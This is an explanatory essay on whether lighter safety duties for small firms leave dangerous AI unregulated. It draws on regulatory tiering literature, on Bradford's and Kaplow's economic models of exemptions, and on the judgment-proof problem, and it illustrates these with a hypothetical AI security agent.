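# Lighter safety rules for small firms, and whether they leave dangerous AI unregulated

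## What it means to tier safety duties by size

Safety laws often put heavier duties on large firms than on small ones, a practice called tiering. For example, small employers have to keep fewer injury records than big ones, and the biggest banks face closer scrutiny than local ones. A tier is a class of actors or products that share one set of duties under a law. *Reducing the Regulatory Burden* (Bickerdyke and Lattimore, 1997), a study for Australia's Industry Commission, defines regulatory tiering as applying requirements differently according to firm size. The EU and several American states also use tiering in their AI laws. Supporters want to spare small firms costs that large ones absorb easily, while critics fear that dangerous activity will concentrate where the duties are lightest.

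Two hypothetical firms, one with 20 staff and the other with 20,000, sell the same AI agent (software that carries out a task of many steps by itself). The agent searches a customer's computer network for security flaws and proves each one by breaking in. Each firm has 1,000 customers. A dishonest customer could aim the agent at somebody else's network, and the damage would be the same whichever firm sold it. Lawmakers are considering four duties for sellers: test the product before release, check who the buyers are, report serious incidents, and pay for an outside audit every year. The large firm has a compliance department that can do this work, but at the small firm it would fall to the people who write the code. Should the small firm owe all four duties?

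### Two meanings of proportionality

The usual reply is that duties should be proportionate, but people use the word in two senses, which lead to opposite answers here. Duties can be proportionate to risk, so that an actor has greater duties when its activity is more likely to cause harm or would cause worse harm. They can also be proportionate to capacity, meaning the staff, money and expertise an actor can spend on compliance.

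If safety duties depend on risk, the two firms have the same duties. The large firm would have heavier ones if it had a hundred times as many customers, but because of those customers, not its payroll. If duties depend on capacity, the small firm has lighter ones, even though a break-in using its product does just as much damage.

Workplace safety law in New South Wales bases an employer's duties almost entirely on risk. Employers must do what is "reasonably practicable" to keep people safe. They may consider cost only after assessing the danger and the ways of reducing it, and cost justifies omitting a precaution only when it is grossly out of proportion to the risk. *Reasonably practicable*, the guidance from the state regulator, SafeWork NSW, includes the heading "Capacity to pay is not relevant". If two businesses face the same hazard in similar situations, the poorer one may not give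 people less protection, and a business that cannot afford a reasonable precaution should give up the activity. Safe Work Australia's national guideline, *The meaning of 'reasonably practicable'*, has the same rule, and so does British space law. Under the UK Government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, the regulator may not consider an applicant's size or finances when judging whether the applicant has reduced the risks of a launch far enough.

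In the capacity sense, tiering matches duties to what a firm can manage. The OECD, in its work on testing how new rules affect small firms, notes that these firms have limited resources and find the law cumbersome to understand and comply with.

Many policy documents treat matching duties to risk and matching them to a firm's resources as the same thing. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that a proportionate rule matches obligations to risk so that organisations have the resources to comply. A rule can do both only if the organisations that pose the risk are also the ones with the resources. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Application of proportionality* (2026) says rules should fit a bank's risk profile and its importance to the financial system, but the capacity it considers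 is the supervisor's rather than the bank's.

The hard case is the low-capacity actor, one with few people, little money or little expertise for compliance, whose activity is still dangerous. When Judith Hackitt presented a plan by Britain's Health and Safety Executive to cut paperwork, she warned small businesses that it is "a dangerous mistake to assume that small business equals low risk in ..." (Forkliftaction, *When it comes to protection, size does not matter*).

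### What lawmakers can measure

Lawmakers who tier by risk want to know how likely harm is and how bad it would be. They can't learn either from a firm's accounts, so they choose something they can count and set a cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues call this a threshold, a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to actors above it. The legal examples below are all theirs.

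| Quantity | Example of a threshold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | US employers with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs | A small team with a powerful tool |
| Revenue | US businesses earning under $500,000 a year escape some record-keeping under labour law | A dangerous product that its maker gives away |
| Assets | US banks with $250 billion or more get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve | Danger that takes little capital to create |
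| Users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face heavier duties | A single user who does great harm |
| Volume | US plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, need a permit | Harm that varies from one ton to the next |
| Training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model) | The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations | How widely the developer distributes the model |
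| Intended use | A US limit on lead covers products meant for children of 12 and under | A child who plays with something meant for adults |

Headcount is an especially poor way to set thresholds for AI rules. Bommasani and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a hugely influential model, and add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may also look small by headcount. A headcount threshold would also cover an enormous firm from another industry that was only trying out AI. They advise matching the threshold to the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to protect start-ups, but for a law meant to prevent misuse, they would rather classify models by how they perform on tests of the dangerous ability.

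The measures most closely tied to danger tend to become available late. Evaluators can test a model only once it exists, and nobody can count its users until after release, but a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore favours compute as a first filter, much as EU data protection law requires an impact assessment from anyone who processes personal data "on a large scale". It is more doubtful about letting compute alone determine which precautions a developer must take, except where the threshold is so high that it covers only a few well-resourced developers. That exception concerns developers' capacity, although the rest of the argument is about risk.

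### Five forms of relief

Lawmakers can relieve the 20-person firm in five ways, which differ a good deal in how much protection they sacrifice. A full exemption, or carve-out, excuses a class of actors from a duty. The firm would not have to check its buyers, and presumably some sellers would stop doing so. Simpler paperwork keeps the check but shortens the form that records it. Lower fees reduce what the firm pays for a licence or a review, and lower fines reduce what it pays after breaking a rule. Under lighter supervision, the firm has the same duties as a large firm, but inspectors seldom visit.

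Bickerdyke and Lattimore distinguish between relaxing a rule for small firms and making it easier to follow. Exempting small firms, or holding them to a laxer standard, can reduce the rule's benefit. Help lines, plain guides or a single office for all permits leave the standard unchanged and may even raise compliance. Lower fees and shorter forms are mostly harmless help of this second kind, but some paperwork protects people. Without an incident report, for example, a regulator may not learn that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems.

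The law can allow lower fines for small firms without reducing their safety duties. New South Wales ignores a firm's means when deciding what safety duties it has, but considers them at sentencing. According to a case note by LEAP, a legal software company, the state's District Court in 2017 treated a small business's limited means as relevant but not decisive. The court fined the business $85,000 for unsafe work at height, while acknowledging that the fine could make it insolvent.

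A regulator can supervise small firms more lightly without a statute that provides for it. An inspection has fixed costs, as Bickerdyke and Lattimore observe, so a regulator covers more of an industry's output per dollar by visiting large firms. Two firms with identical legal duties can therefore end up in different tiers of supervision.

A simpler rule doesn't have to be weaker. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants simpler rules for small banks to be more conservative, to make up for being cruder. In an example from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), China drops some capital requirements for small banks but sets them a higher minimum for core capital.

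### Developer, deployer and user

AI products usually involve at least three actors, though the example so far has treated the seller as the only one. The developer trains the model, the deployer uses it in a product or an organisation, and the user gives it instructions. If both security firms built their agent on a third company's model, that company would be the developer, the two firms would be deployers, and their customers would be the users. A threshold based on training compute would then apply to the third company but to neither of the sellers.

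Lawmakers may tier the duties for one of these roles and not the others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes compute thresholds and leading AI companies' safety frameworks for this. Both set out what developers must do as models grow more capable, but include little on who downstream may obtain those capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues likewise suggest that lawmakers may want different duties for a model's original developer and for a firm that later modifies it.

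The danger a small deployer poses depends partly on the duties of companies further up the supply chain. If a 20-person firm rents its model from a developer that screens customers and blocks attacks on hospitals, much of the protection is in place before the firm does anything. If the firm instead uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, it may be able to remove the safeguards.

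### The migration argument

The critics' fear can be set out as an argument with four premises. It will go by the name of the migration argument.

1. The duties or the scrutiny in the lower tier fall short of the danger.
2. Actors in that tier can carry out the dangerous activity.
3. The lighter duties draw the activity into that tier or let it grow there.
4. No other rule catches it.

Therefore tiering raises total harm compared with a feasible alternative.

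Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 fails for the security agent if the small firm is excused from the audit but must still check its buyers, and that check is what keeps criminals out. Premise 2 fails for a nuclear power station, because 20 people cannot run one, but it often holds for software, because copies cost almost nothing. Premise 4 fails if the model's developer screens every buyer, or if criminal law deters the buyer well enough regardless of who the seller is.

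Premise 3, the causal one, would hold if buyers who dislike questions left the large firm for the small one, or if the large firm moved the product into a subsidiary with 20 staff. It could also hold if the small firm stopped hiring to keep its exemption. Bickerdyke and Lattimore describe firms that "hover beneath the threshold, unwilling to grow". *Regulation and small business*, an article by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, finds the same disincentive in a policy that can otherwise raise the net benefit of regulation. But a firm's refusal to grow is rather weak evidence of added danger, since the firm may also sell less of the dangerous product.

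Without premise 3, but with the other premises unchanged, the small firm has the same 1,000 customers after the law as before it, and nobody checks them. This is a gap, meaning dangerous activity that no adequate duty or supervision reaches. It involves no migration, which is a shift of activity into a lower tier because duties there are lighter.

An invented example in Bickerdyke and Lattimore illustrates the difference with numbers. Small firms produce 30% of an industry's output. Under a uniform rule, regulation brings benefits of $10 per unit from small firms and $12 per unit from large firms, an average of $11.40. For a safety rule, those benefits are the harm it prevents. Lighter duties cut the figure for small firms to $7. If no business moves to small firms, the average drops to $10.50, and the whole 90-cent loss comes from the gap. If the small firms' share then rises to 40%, the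 average drops to $10.00, and the extra 50-cent loss comes from migration.

Lighter duties also save money. Once the two researchers count the costs, tiering beats a uniform rule only if the market shift to small firms is small enough. In this example, the uniform rule has a net benefit of $4.48 a unit. Tiering yields $4.68 if the small firms' share rises to 35%, but only $4.43 if it rises to 40%.

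So a gap can be reason enough to oppose a carve-out, even without migration, provided that small firms would have obeyed the full rule. But Bickerdyke and Lattimore note that small firms may be more likely to break some rules, out of ignorance or because they expect nobody to notice. The argument's conclusion mentions a feasible alternative because a uniform duty prevents very little if small firms ignore it.

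To show a gap, investigators need to know who is in the lower tier, what those actors can do, and which duties reach them in practice. Data from a single point in time may be enough. To show migration into the lower tier, they need a comparison, ideally of the same activity before and after the lighter duties began, or of similar products that the threshold does not affect. Without one, a dangerous small firm is little evidence that the law caused migration, because the firm may have started small, as most do, for reasons unrelated to the law.

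Gaps and migration also call for different remedies. Lawmakers can close a gap by extending the one duty that matters to the lower tier, or by paying for inspectors to enforce a duty already there. To counter migration, they can attach the duty to the product, so that it still applies when the agent moves to the subsidiary, or count a whole corporate group as one firm. Easing the large firm's duties would also reduce the incentive to move to the small one, but it would leave the small firm's 1,000 buyers as unchecked as before. If lawmakers instead add checks at the large firm, safety improves there and the gap stays the same size, provided buyers don't migrate. If they do, each new check sends some of them to the small firm, and part of the safety gained is lost.

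## Why lighter duties for small firms can be justified

Complying with safety rules can cost far more per user at a small firm than at a large one. Suppose a yearly safety audit costs €200,000 at a firm of any size and prevents €2 of harm per user. At a company with a million users, the audit costs 20 cents per user, a tenth of the harm it prevents. At a company with 5,000 users, it costs €40 per user, and society spends €200,000 to prevent €10,000 of harm. Defenders of lighter duties can therefore accept that small firms do harm and still argue that full duties would cost more than the harm they would prevent.

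The US Congress adopted a version of this argument in the *Regulatory Flexibility Act* of 1980. Congress found that uniform rules had burdened small businesses out of proportion to their resources, even though small firms may not have caused the problems behind the rules. It also found that such rules had harmed competition and discouraged entrepreneurs, and that treating all firms alike can waste regulators' resources. The Act requires federal agencies to estimate how a proposed rule would affect small firms and to consider milder versions, such as a later deadline, simpler reports or an exemption, but it doesn't exempt any firms itself. An agency can skip the analysis if it certifies that the rule won't have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. In its *Statement of Actions Letter* (2025), the SBA Office of Advocacy, which argues for small firms inside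 the federal government, alleges that agencies wrongly treated about two-thirds of the most important rules as too minor to analyse. It puts the cost to small firms at over $100 billion, without subtracting any harm the rules prevented.

### Where the extra cost comes from

In *Does Size Matter?*, the law professor C. Steven Bradford (2004) attributes the burden of regulation on small firms mainly to fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a firm produces. Someone has to find out that a rule exists, work out whether it applies, design the forms and train the staff. A company selling shares to the public writes much the same disclosure document whether it is raising $1 million or $100 million. Large firms may also do the repetitive work more cheaply because they can employ a specialist, while at a small firm the owner fills in the forms.

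A small firm can hire a consultant who spreads the cost of learning the rules over many clients, but Bradford points out that the fee is still largely fixed for each client. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem with AI rules, noting that large companies hire compliance teams while smaller ones pay consultants or build the expertise from scratch. According to an estimate cited in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of AI system.

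Some published figures on compliance costs need to be treated with care. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites research in which a tripling of compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. If revenue stays constant, this means compliance already took up a tenth of the start-up's revenue before the increase. Bickerdyke and Lattimore estimate the average small Australian firm's disadvantage against large firms at only about 1% of turnover, though they call the evidence sketchy.

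### What researchers have measured

For individual rules, the evidence mostly supports Bradford. In one Australian study that Bickerdyke and Lattimore report, collecting income tax from employees' pay cost the smallest firms 0.64% of turnover and the largest 0.01%. The pattern was similar in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American accounting law passed after the Enron scandal. The smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while companies worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to government figures in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*.

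Congress later excused many smaller and newer companies from one part of that law, the duty to have an outside auditor vouch for their financial controls. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a sample of companies that had lost the exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. The GAO also looked at what investors may lose when companies are exempt. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of the exempt small companies had to make material corrections to their accounts each year, against 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that had to have the auditor's check. The rate was 4% among "emerging growth" companies, which are exempt for up to five years. These companies are generally young, so the missing check may not be the reason for their higher rate.

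Estimates of the total cost of all rules are much less reliable. Bradford cites one that American firms with fewer than 20 staff spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. But he warns that firms have a political incentive to exaggerate when researchers ask what a rule costs them. Existing exemptions also distort the comparison, since small firms may be paying to comply with a weaker rule.

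Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, found that large American factories spent more on controlling pollution, relative to output, than small ones. This contradicts a claim that environmental rules cost small firms almost five times as much per employee as large ones. In census surveys from 1974 to 2005, with more than 320,000 yearly observations, plants with at least 1,000 workers spent between $1.92 and $5.49 more per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50. The range is wide because 51% of the smallest plants reported spending nothing. The lower figure is based on accepting those zeros as true, and the higher one on treating them as spending that the survey missed. The economists conclude that lighter rules or lighter enforcement for small plants more than offset any economies of scale.

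Medium-sized firms may bear the heaviest regulatory burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses pay records from about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulatory tasks. The share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, and then falls. At its peak, it is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The paper attributes the rise to exemptions for small firms and the fall to specialists at large ones. The estimate omits outside consultants, whom small firms may need most, and doesn't separate out the cost of setting up a compliance system.

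This evidence weakens the claim that American small firms need more relief, but it doesn't refute the theory that a uniform rule costs small firms more per unit. American small firms don't face uniform rules, and the relief they already have may be why their measured costs are low.

### Bradford's threshold

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) developed the earlier theory. In its model, a regulator taxes a harmful by-product, and collecting the tax imposes costs on both the firm and the agency. Firms differ in how much they have of a scarce resource, such as managerial talent. When compliance has economies of scale, tiering can in some circumstances be "Pareto-superior" to a uniform rule, meaning it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

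Bradford's model is simpler. Let *n* be the size of the regulated activity, here the number of users. A rule prevents harm worth *b* per user, and complying costs a fixed sum *F* plus *v* per user. The benefit is *bn* and the cost is *F* + *vn*, so the rule pays only where

*n* > *F* / (*b* − *v*).

For example, if a rule has a fixed cost of €200,000 a year, costs another €1 per user and prevents €3 of harm per user, then *b* − *v* is €2 and the threshold is 100,000 users.

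| Users | Harm prevented | Cost of the rule | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €30,000 | €210,000 | −€180,000 |
| 100,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |
| 1,000,000 | €3,000,000 | €1,200,000 | €1,800,000 |

Exempting every firm below 100,000 users raises the total net benefit, even though the exempt firms then do more harm.

Bradford argues that a firm's size should usually be measured by whatever makes the rule's benefit grow, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or tons emitted for a pollution limit. If that is hard to measure, a regulator can use a close proxy. The two security firms in the earlier example have the same number of customers, so the model gives no reason to treat them differently. Headcount may become an even worse proxy as AI spreads. *AI and the Economy* (2026) cites a New York Times report on Medvi, an online health company with two employees that was reportedly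 on track for $1.8 billion in annual revenue.

Exemptions also have costs. A regulator must enforce the threshold, firms must work out whether they fall below it, and some will reorganise to get below it, which the next section examines. If these costs come to €50,000 per exempt firm in the example, the threshold drops from 100,000 users to 75,000. If they exceed €200,000, no exemption is worthwhile.

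The threshold also differs from duty to duty. A simple incident report with a fixed cost of €5,000 and a net benefit of 50 cents per user covers its cost once a firm has 10,000 users. A firm with 50,000 users should therefore have to file reports but be exempt from the €200,000 rule. Bradford accepts such intermediate tiers but maintains that below some size even the lightest tier costs more than it is worth.

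Protecting small firms is not a goal in itself in Bradford's model. Bradford imagines five small firms, each of which would pay 100 to comply with a rule that prevents 90 of harm per firm. If the firms stay separate, it is better to exempt them. But if they can merge at a cost of 50, and the combined firm can comply for 350, it is better to apply the rule and let them merge, because the total cost of 400 is less than the 450 of harm prevented.

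The same reasoning favours sending inspectors to the largest firms first. It is unclear whether American agencies do this. Becker and colleagues consider lighter enforcement a possible reason for small plants' low spending, but Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that differences in enforcement explain the pattern they observed.

### Competition and new firms

Fixed costs also raise the smallest size at which a firm can survive, and they deter newcomers whose mere presence might keep prices down. Incumbents can profit from a costly rule if it drives out enough rivals, which gives them a motive to support it. (The section on American frontier AI laws covers lobbying over AI thresholds.) Bradford finds the evidence for such profits mixed. One study concluded that large drug companies gained from regulation in the 1960s because it reduced competition from smaller ones, but another found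 no similar gain for large cotton producers from limits on cotton dust.

*Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, by Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, compared American industries using nearly five decades of federal rules. It found that when the number of restrictions on an industry rises by 10%, the number of small firms in it falls by about 0.5%, with no similar change among large firms. The effect is modest, but it compounds when rules accumulate for several years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, and concludes that its costs fell on small firms and that the resulting concentration benefited large ones. Those costs were fairly small, with technology firms' profits falling by 2.1% and production costs rising by 0.1% to 0.6%.

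Tiering helps competition only in some markets. Bickerdyke and Lattimore think it is most likely to help where a uniform rule would leave a few large firms with the power to set prices, or where large firms offer no close substitute for what small ones sell, as in hairdressing. They think compliance costs are unlikely to affect the typical small firm's competitive position much, so they usually prefer to simplify rules for everybody. AI may be one of the markets where tiering does help. *AI and the Economy* argues that high development costs and cheap copies already push AI-intensive industries towards concentration, which makes each surviving rival more valuable. But it also suggests that compliance is only one of the barriers rivals face.

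Bradford raises a harder objection by asking why governments should compensate small firms for the cost of obeying the law. Large firms also have cheaper machinery and distribution, and economists don't usually ask governments to compensate small firms for that. He answers that an exemption is justified only if it increases the rule's net benefit. Lost competition can count as a harm in that calculation, but helping small firms compete isn't a separate reason for relief.

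If the aim is to encourage new firms, size may be the wrong criterion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues in *To Do* (2018) that American relief favours small businesses that are often unproductive, and that Congress should instead help firms less than two years old. But if AI safety rules exempted young firms, a start-up could release a dangerous model before the rules applied to it.

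### When harm doesn't grow with size

The formula assumes that a firm with half as many users does half as much preventable harm. Bradford concedes that this may not be true. The law professor Richard Pierce has argued that small firms cause more than their share of the wrongs that regulation tries to prevent, while populists such as Ralph Nader blame large firms. Bradford draws a curve for each view, showing how a rule's benefit changes with firm size, and finds that an exemption is still justified in both cases. Both curves start at zero, so the benefit approaches zero as the firm shrinks while the fixed cost stays the same, and below some size the cost must exceed the benefit.

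That proof fails if the benefit doesn't shrink with the size of the firm. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a €50 million accident from 1% to 0.5%, preventing an expected €250,000 of harm a year (0.5% of €50 million). If the chance and the damage are the same at a firm of any size, so is the benefit. With a fixed cost of €200,000 and negligible costs per user, the benefit exceeds the cost whether the firm has ten users or ten million. With a fixed cost of €300,000, the cost would exceed the benefit at every size, so there would still be no reason to exempt only small firms.

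Bradford doesn't consider a harm of this kind. He comes closest in a footnote about lifts for disabled people. A lift usually does more good in a building with 10,000 visitors a day than in one with two, but perhaps not if both are disabled. He also concedes that without fixed costs there is no general case for an exemption, because whether one is justified then depends on the shapes of the two curves. A fixed benefit undermines the general case in the same way.

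Many rules prevent both kinds of harm. Let *A* be the part of the benefit that is the same at every firm. The rule's benefits then exceed its costs at firms with more than (*F* − *A*) / (*b* − *v*) users. In the earlier example, a fixed benefit of €150,000 lowers the threshold from 100,000 users to 25,000, and a fixed benefit of €200,000 or more removes the threshold.

Biased hiring software fits Bradford's assumption well. A tool that wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred does about twice as much damage if employers use it on twice as many people. Lawmakers could reasonably exempt a vendor from an expensive audit if its tool screens a few hundred applicants a year, provided that they base the exemption on the number of applicants rather than the size of the vendor's staff.

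Misuse that could kill many people is different, but not only because the harm is greater. Suppose one AI user in ten million would attempt an attack causing €10 billion of damage, these people choose a seller at random, and a rule would stop half of them. The expected harm still grows with the number of users, and Bradford's formula still applies. But the rule would prevent an expected €500 of harm per user, so with the same €200,000 fixed cost and negligible costs per user, the threshold is only 400 users.

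People planning an attack, however, look for a model that is capable enough and a seller that will let them use it, and they need only one of each. The chance that a particular firm supplies them depends on what its model can do and how carefully it checks buyers, and hardly at all on how many other customers it has. The number of customers also matters little if thieves steal a model before its release, when it has no users. A small developer may deserve an exemption from rules against such harms if its model is weak, but the firm's size would not be the reason.

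The security agent from the earlier example can do both kinds of damage. Ordinary break-ins by dishonest customers probably increase with sales, while a single buyer could shut down a hospital network. A small seller may well be unable to afford the €200,000 cost of complying with a rule that prevents €250,000 of expected harm. By Bradford's reasoning, the rule should still apply, even if it puts the firm out of business.

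## How an exemption can attract harmful activity

An exemption gives some firms a reason to change size and some customers a reason to change supplier. Suppose an industry makes 100 units of a dangerous product a year, and small firms make 10 of them. Each unit causes harm of 1 if its maker follows the full rules and 5 if its maker is exempt.

| | Regulated units | Exempt units | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
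| Uniform rule | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Exemption, with no response | 90 | 10 | 140 |
| Exemption that draws 15 more units | 75 | 25 | 200 |

Even if nobody responds to the exemption, the gap it leaves adds 40 to total harm, because small firms now make their 10 units less safely. If the exemption also draws 15 units away from regulated firms, the harm from each rises by 4, so migration adds another 60. If the 15 units are instead extra business and the regulated firms still make 90, total harm is 215.

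In the last row of the table, exempt firms make a quarter of the units but cause 125 of the 200 in harm. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) mentions a real case from China, where small manufacturers under weaker regulation were an important source of pollution and the government decided to close many small firms that polluted the water. This case alone doesn't show that weaker regulation drew polluting activity to small firms.

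### Five routes into the exempt tier

Suppose a law exempts sellers with fewer than 50 staff from checking who buys the security agent described earlier. Sales of the agent could end up with exempt firms in at least five ways.

| Route | Example | Likely trace in data on firm size |
|---|---|---|
| Staying small | A firm with 49 staff turns down work to avoid hiring a fiftieth person | A cluster just below the line |
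| Splitting | The large firm moves the agent into a subsidiary with 20 staff | More small firms, unless the law counts the group as one |
| New entry | Founders plan a firm that will never have more than 49 staff | More small firms, perhaps in a cluster |
| Outsourcing | The large firm pays a small one to sell the agent for it | Little or none |
| Winning market share | Buyers who dislike questions switch to the small firm | Little or none |

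The routes differ in how much harm they add. A firm that stays small sells less of the product, which may reduce harm unless rivals pick up the sales. Splitting and outsourcing keep the sales and remove the check. Outsourcing can also put a product in the hands of a small firm that could never have built it. When buyers switch supplier, no firm has to do anything to avoid the law, so an investigator who looks only for avoidance will miss the change. (Later sections look for it among pharmacies that mix their own drugs and lenders that aren't banks.)

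### Kaplow's model

Bradford's formula takes each firm's size as given, while Kaplow lets firms choose how much to produce and whether to operate at all. Some firms are more efficient than others, but the regulator can see only their output. Any exemption must therefore cover all firms that produce less than a certain amount, not just those that would struggle to comply, so an efficient firm can qualify by cutting production.

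Compliance has a fixed cost and a cost per unit, as in Bradford's formula. In Kaplow's notation, compliance reduces the harm from each unit from *h*<sub>N</sub> to *h*<sub>R</sub>, which is still greater than zero. Since firms don't pay for this harm, they tend to produce too much whether or not they are exempt.

With an exemption, firms typically fall into three groups. The most efficient produce well above the exempt amount and comply with the rule. The least efficient produce less than the exempt amount, so the rule doesn't affect them. Firms in between produce exactly the exempt amount. Some of these would have produced more under a uniform rule, but cut back to avoid the rule. Others would have produced less under a uniform rule, or closed because they couldn't cover the cost of complying.

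A firm that cuts production to become exempt can raise or lower the total harm it causes. Suppose it makes 100 regulated units, each causing harm of 1, and cuts production to 40 units to qualify. Its total harm rises from 100 to 200 if each exempt unit causes harm of 5, but falls to 80 if each causes harm of 2. In general, harm falls if exempt output times harm per exempt unit (*h*<sub>N</sub>) is less than regulated output times harm per regulated unit (*h*<sub>R</sub>). In Kaplow's model, firms can be too reluctant to shrink as well as too eager, although economists usually treat a firm's decision to shrink as a drawback of the exemption.

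Higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a more generous exemption. Suppose a firm would make the same profit whether it complied or shrank to qualify for the exemption. If shrinking saves it €80,000 in compliance costs, it must also lose €80,000 of profit on the sales it gives up. These amounts cancel out for society too, so the only net effect of shrinking is the change in harm.

The difference between Kaplow's reasoning and Bradford's is clearer for the smallest firms. Suppose a firm would make a profit of €30,000 if exempt while doing €50,000 of harm, and compliance would cost it €200,000. By Bradford's formula, the firm should be exempt, because compliance would cost more than the €50,000 of harm it could prevent at most. But under a uniform rule the firm would close rather than pay €200,000, so society would lose €30,000 of profit and avoid €50,000 of harm. The uniform rule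 is therefore better by €20,000, and would be even if compliance cost €2 million. If the firm's profit were €80,000, the exemption would be better. Kaplow concludes that the best exemption can be zero however much compliance costs, because an exemption may mostly keep firms in business that do more harm than good.

A rule can also do good in this model without any firm complying with it. Suppose the largest firm in an unregulated industry makes 100 units, its most profitable output. The government imposes a costly rule on any firm that makes more than 99. The firm drops the hundredth unit, which was barely profitable, and society avoids harm of 5. The rule works as a cap on output, and Kaplow shows that such a cap is sometimes better than any lower threshold that would make some firms comply.

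A tax on exempt firms' output to address the extra harm they cause should equal the harm per unit if every firm is exempt. When some firms remain regulated, the best tax on exempt output alone is lower, and may be zero. Suppose each exempt unit causes harm of 5, and a firm can make either 40 exempt units, with a total harm of 200, or 300 regulated units, with a total harm of 300. A tax of 5 per exempt unit costs the firm 200 if it stays small and nothing if it grows, so the tax pushes it towards the more harmful choice.

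If the government can also tax regulated output, it should charge 5 per exempt unit and 1 per regulated unit. Each firm then pays for all the harm it does, and Kaplow finds that regulation could be voluntary. A firm would comply if that cost less than paying the higher tax, and its choice would be best for society. But few governments tax output this way.

Some of these results depend on Kaplow's assumptions. The product's price is fixed in the model, so when one firm cuts production, rivals have no reason to make more. Kaplow expects the effects of lower output to be weaker if the price can change. The model also leaves out the possibility that firms split up. If the firm with 100 units divides into three exempt firms, it can keep making 100 units, and any benefit of lower output disappears. Like Bradford's formula, the model treats harm as proportional to output.

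### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Lawmakers might exempt small firms from safety rules and rely on lawsuits to keep them careful. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, and one that owns too little to pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000 and treats it as if it were $30,000. Such people have too little reason to be careful or to avoid risky work.

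Let *x* be the money a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident and *L* the loss if one happens. Society wants the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. If the firm has assets *y*, which are smaller than *L*, and must pay for any accident it causes, it will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. (This assumes that it has no insurance and cares only about its average return.)

Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It would prevent an expected $5,000 of harm, so the firm ought to take it. But a firm with only $30,000 can't pay more than that, so the precaution would save it just $1,500 in expected payments, and it skips the precaution. Only firms with more than $40,000 would save money by taking it.

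Shavell finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless. The firm with $30,000 now spends the $2,000 on the precaution, because doing so removes a 10% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $3,000. Firms with less than $20,000 still won't. The negligence rule also does little to limit the amount of risky work, since a firm pays nothing for accidents it causes despite being careful.

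Insurance often doesn't solve this problem. If the firm with $30,000 insures itself for $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, firms with few enough assets choose not to buy insurance. Those that do buy it may become less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions.

A judgment-proof firm's advantage over its rivals grows with the danger of the work. A well-funded company bidding for a job with a 10% chance of a $100,000 accident must allow $10,000 for liability. The firm with $30,000 must allow only $3,000, so it can bid up to $7,000 less. On a job with a 0.1% chance of the same accident, its advantage is only $70. Kaplow notes that small firms' inability to pay is a standard argument for having safety rules as well as lawsuits, yet lawmakers often exempt those firms from the rules.

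Large companies can use this advantage by outsourcing dangerous work. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company, Life Sciences Products, in 1973. Two former Allied employees owned and ran the company, which bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the pesticide back to it. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid. Allied didn't need an exemption to do this, because a fine does little to deter a company that can't pay it.

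In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, when the damages are large and a firm has had years to arrange its affairs to avoid paying them. Their regression analysis covers small firms that entered the market between 1967 and 1980. They argue that changes to liability law in the early 1970s encouraged firms to spin off hazardous work, and they link those changes to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. Kaplow describes the result as a large increase in small companies in hazardous sectors.

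These figures count firms rather than injuries or illnesses. New firms may also have entered because tougher liability made existing producers cut output, which raises prices. Newcomers can profit from the higher prices even if they have ample money to pay for any harm they do. A rise in the number of small firms therefore doesn't prove that large ones were shedding dangerous work.

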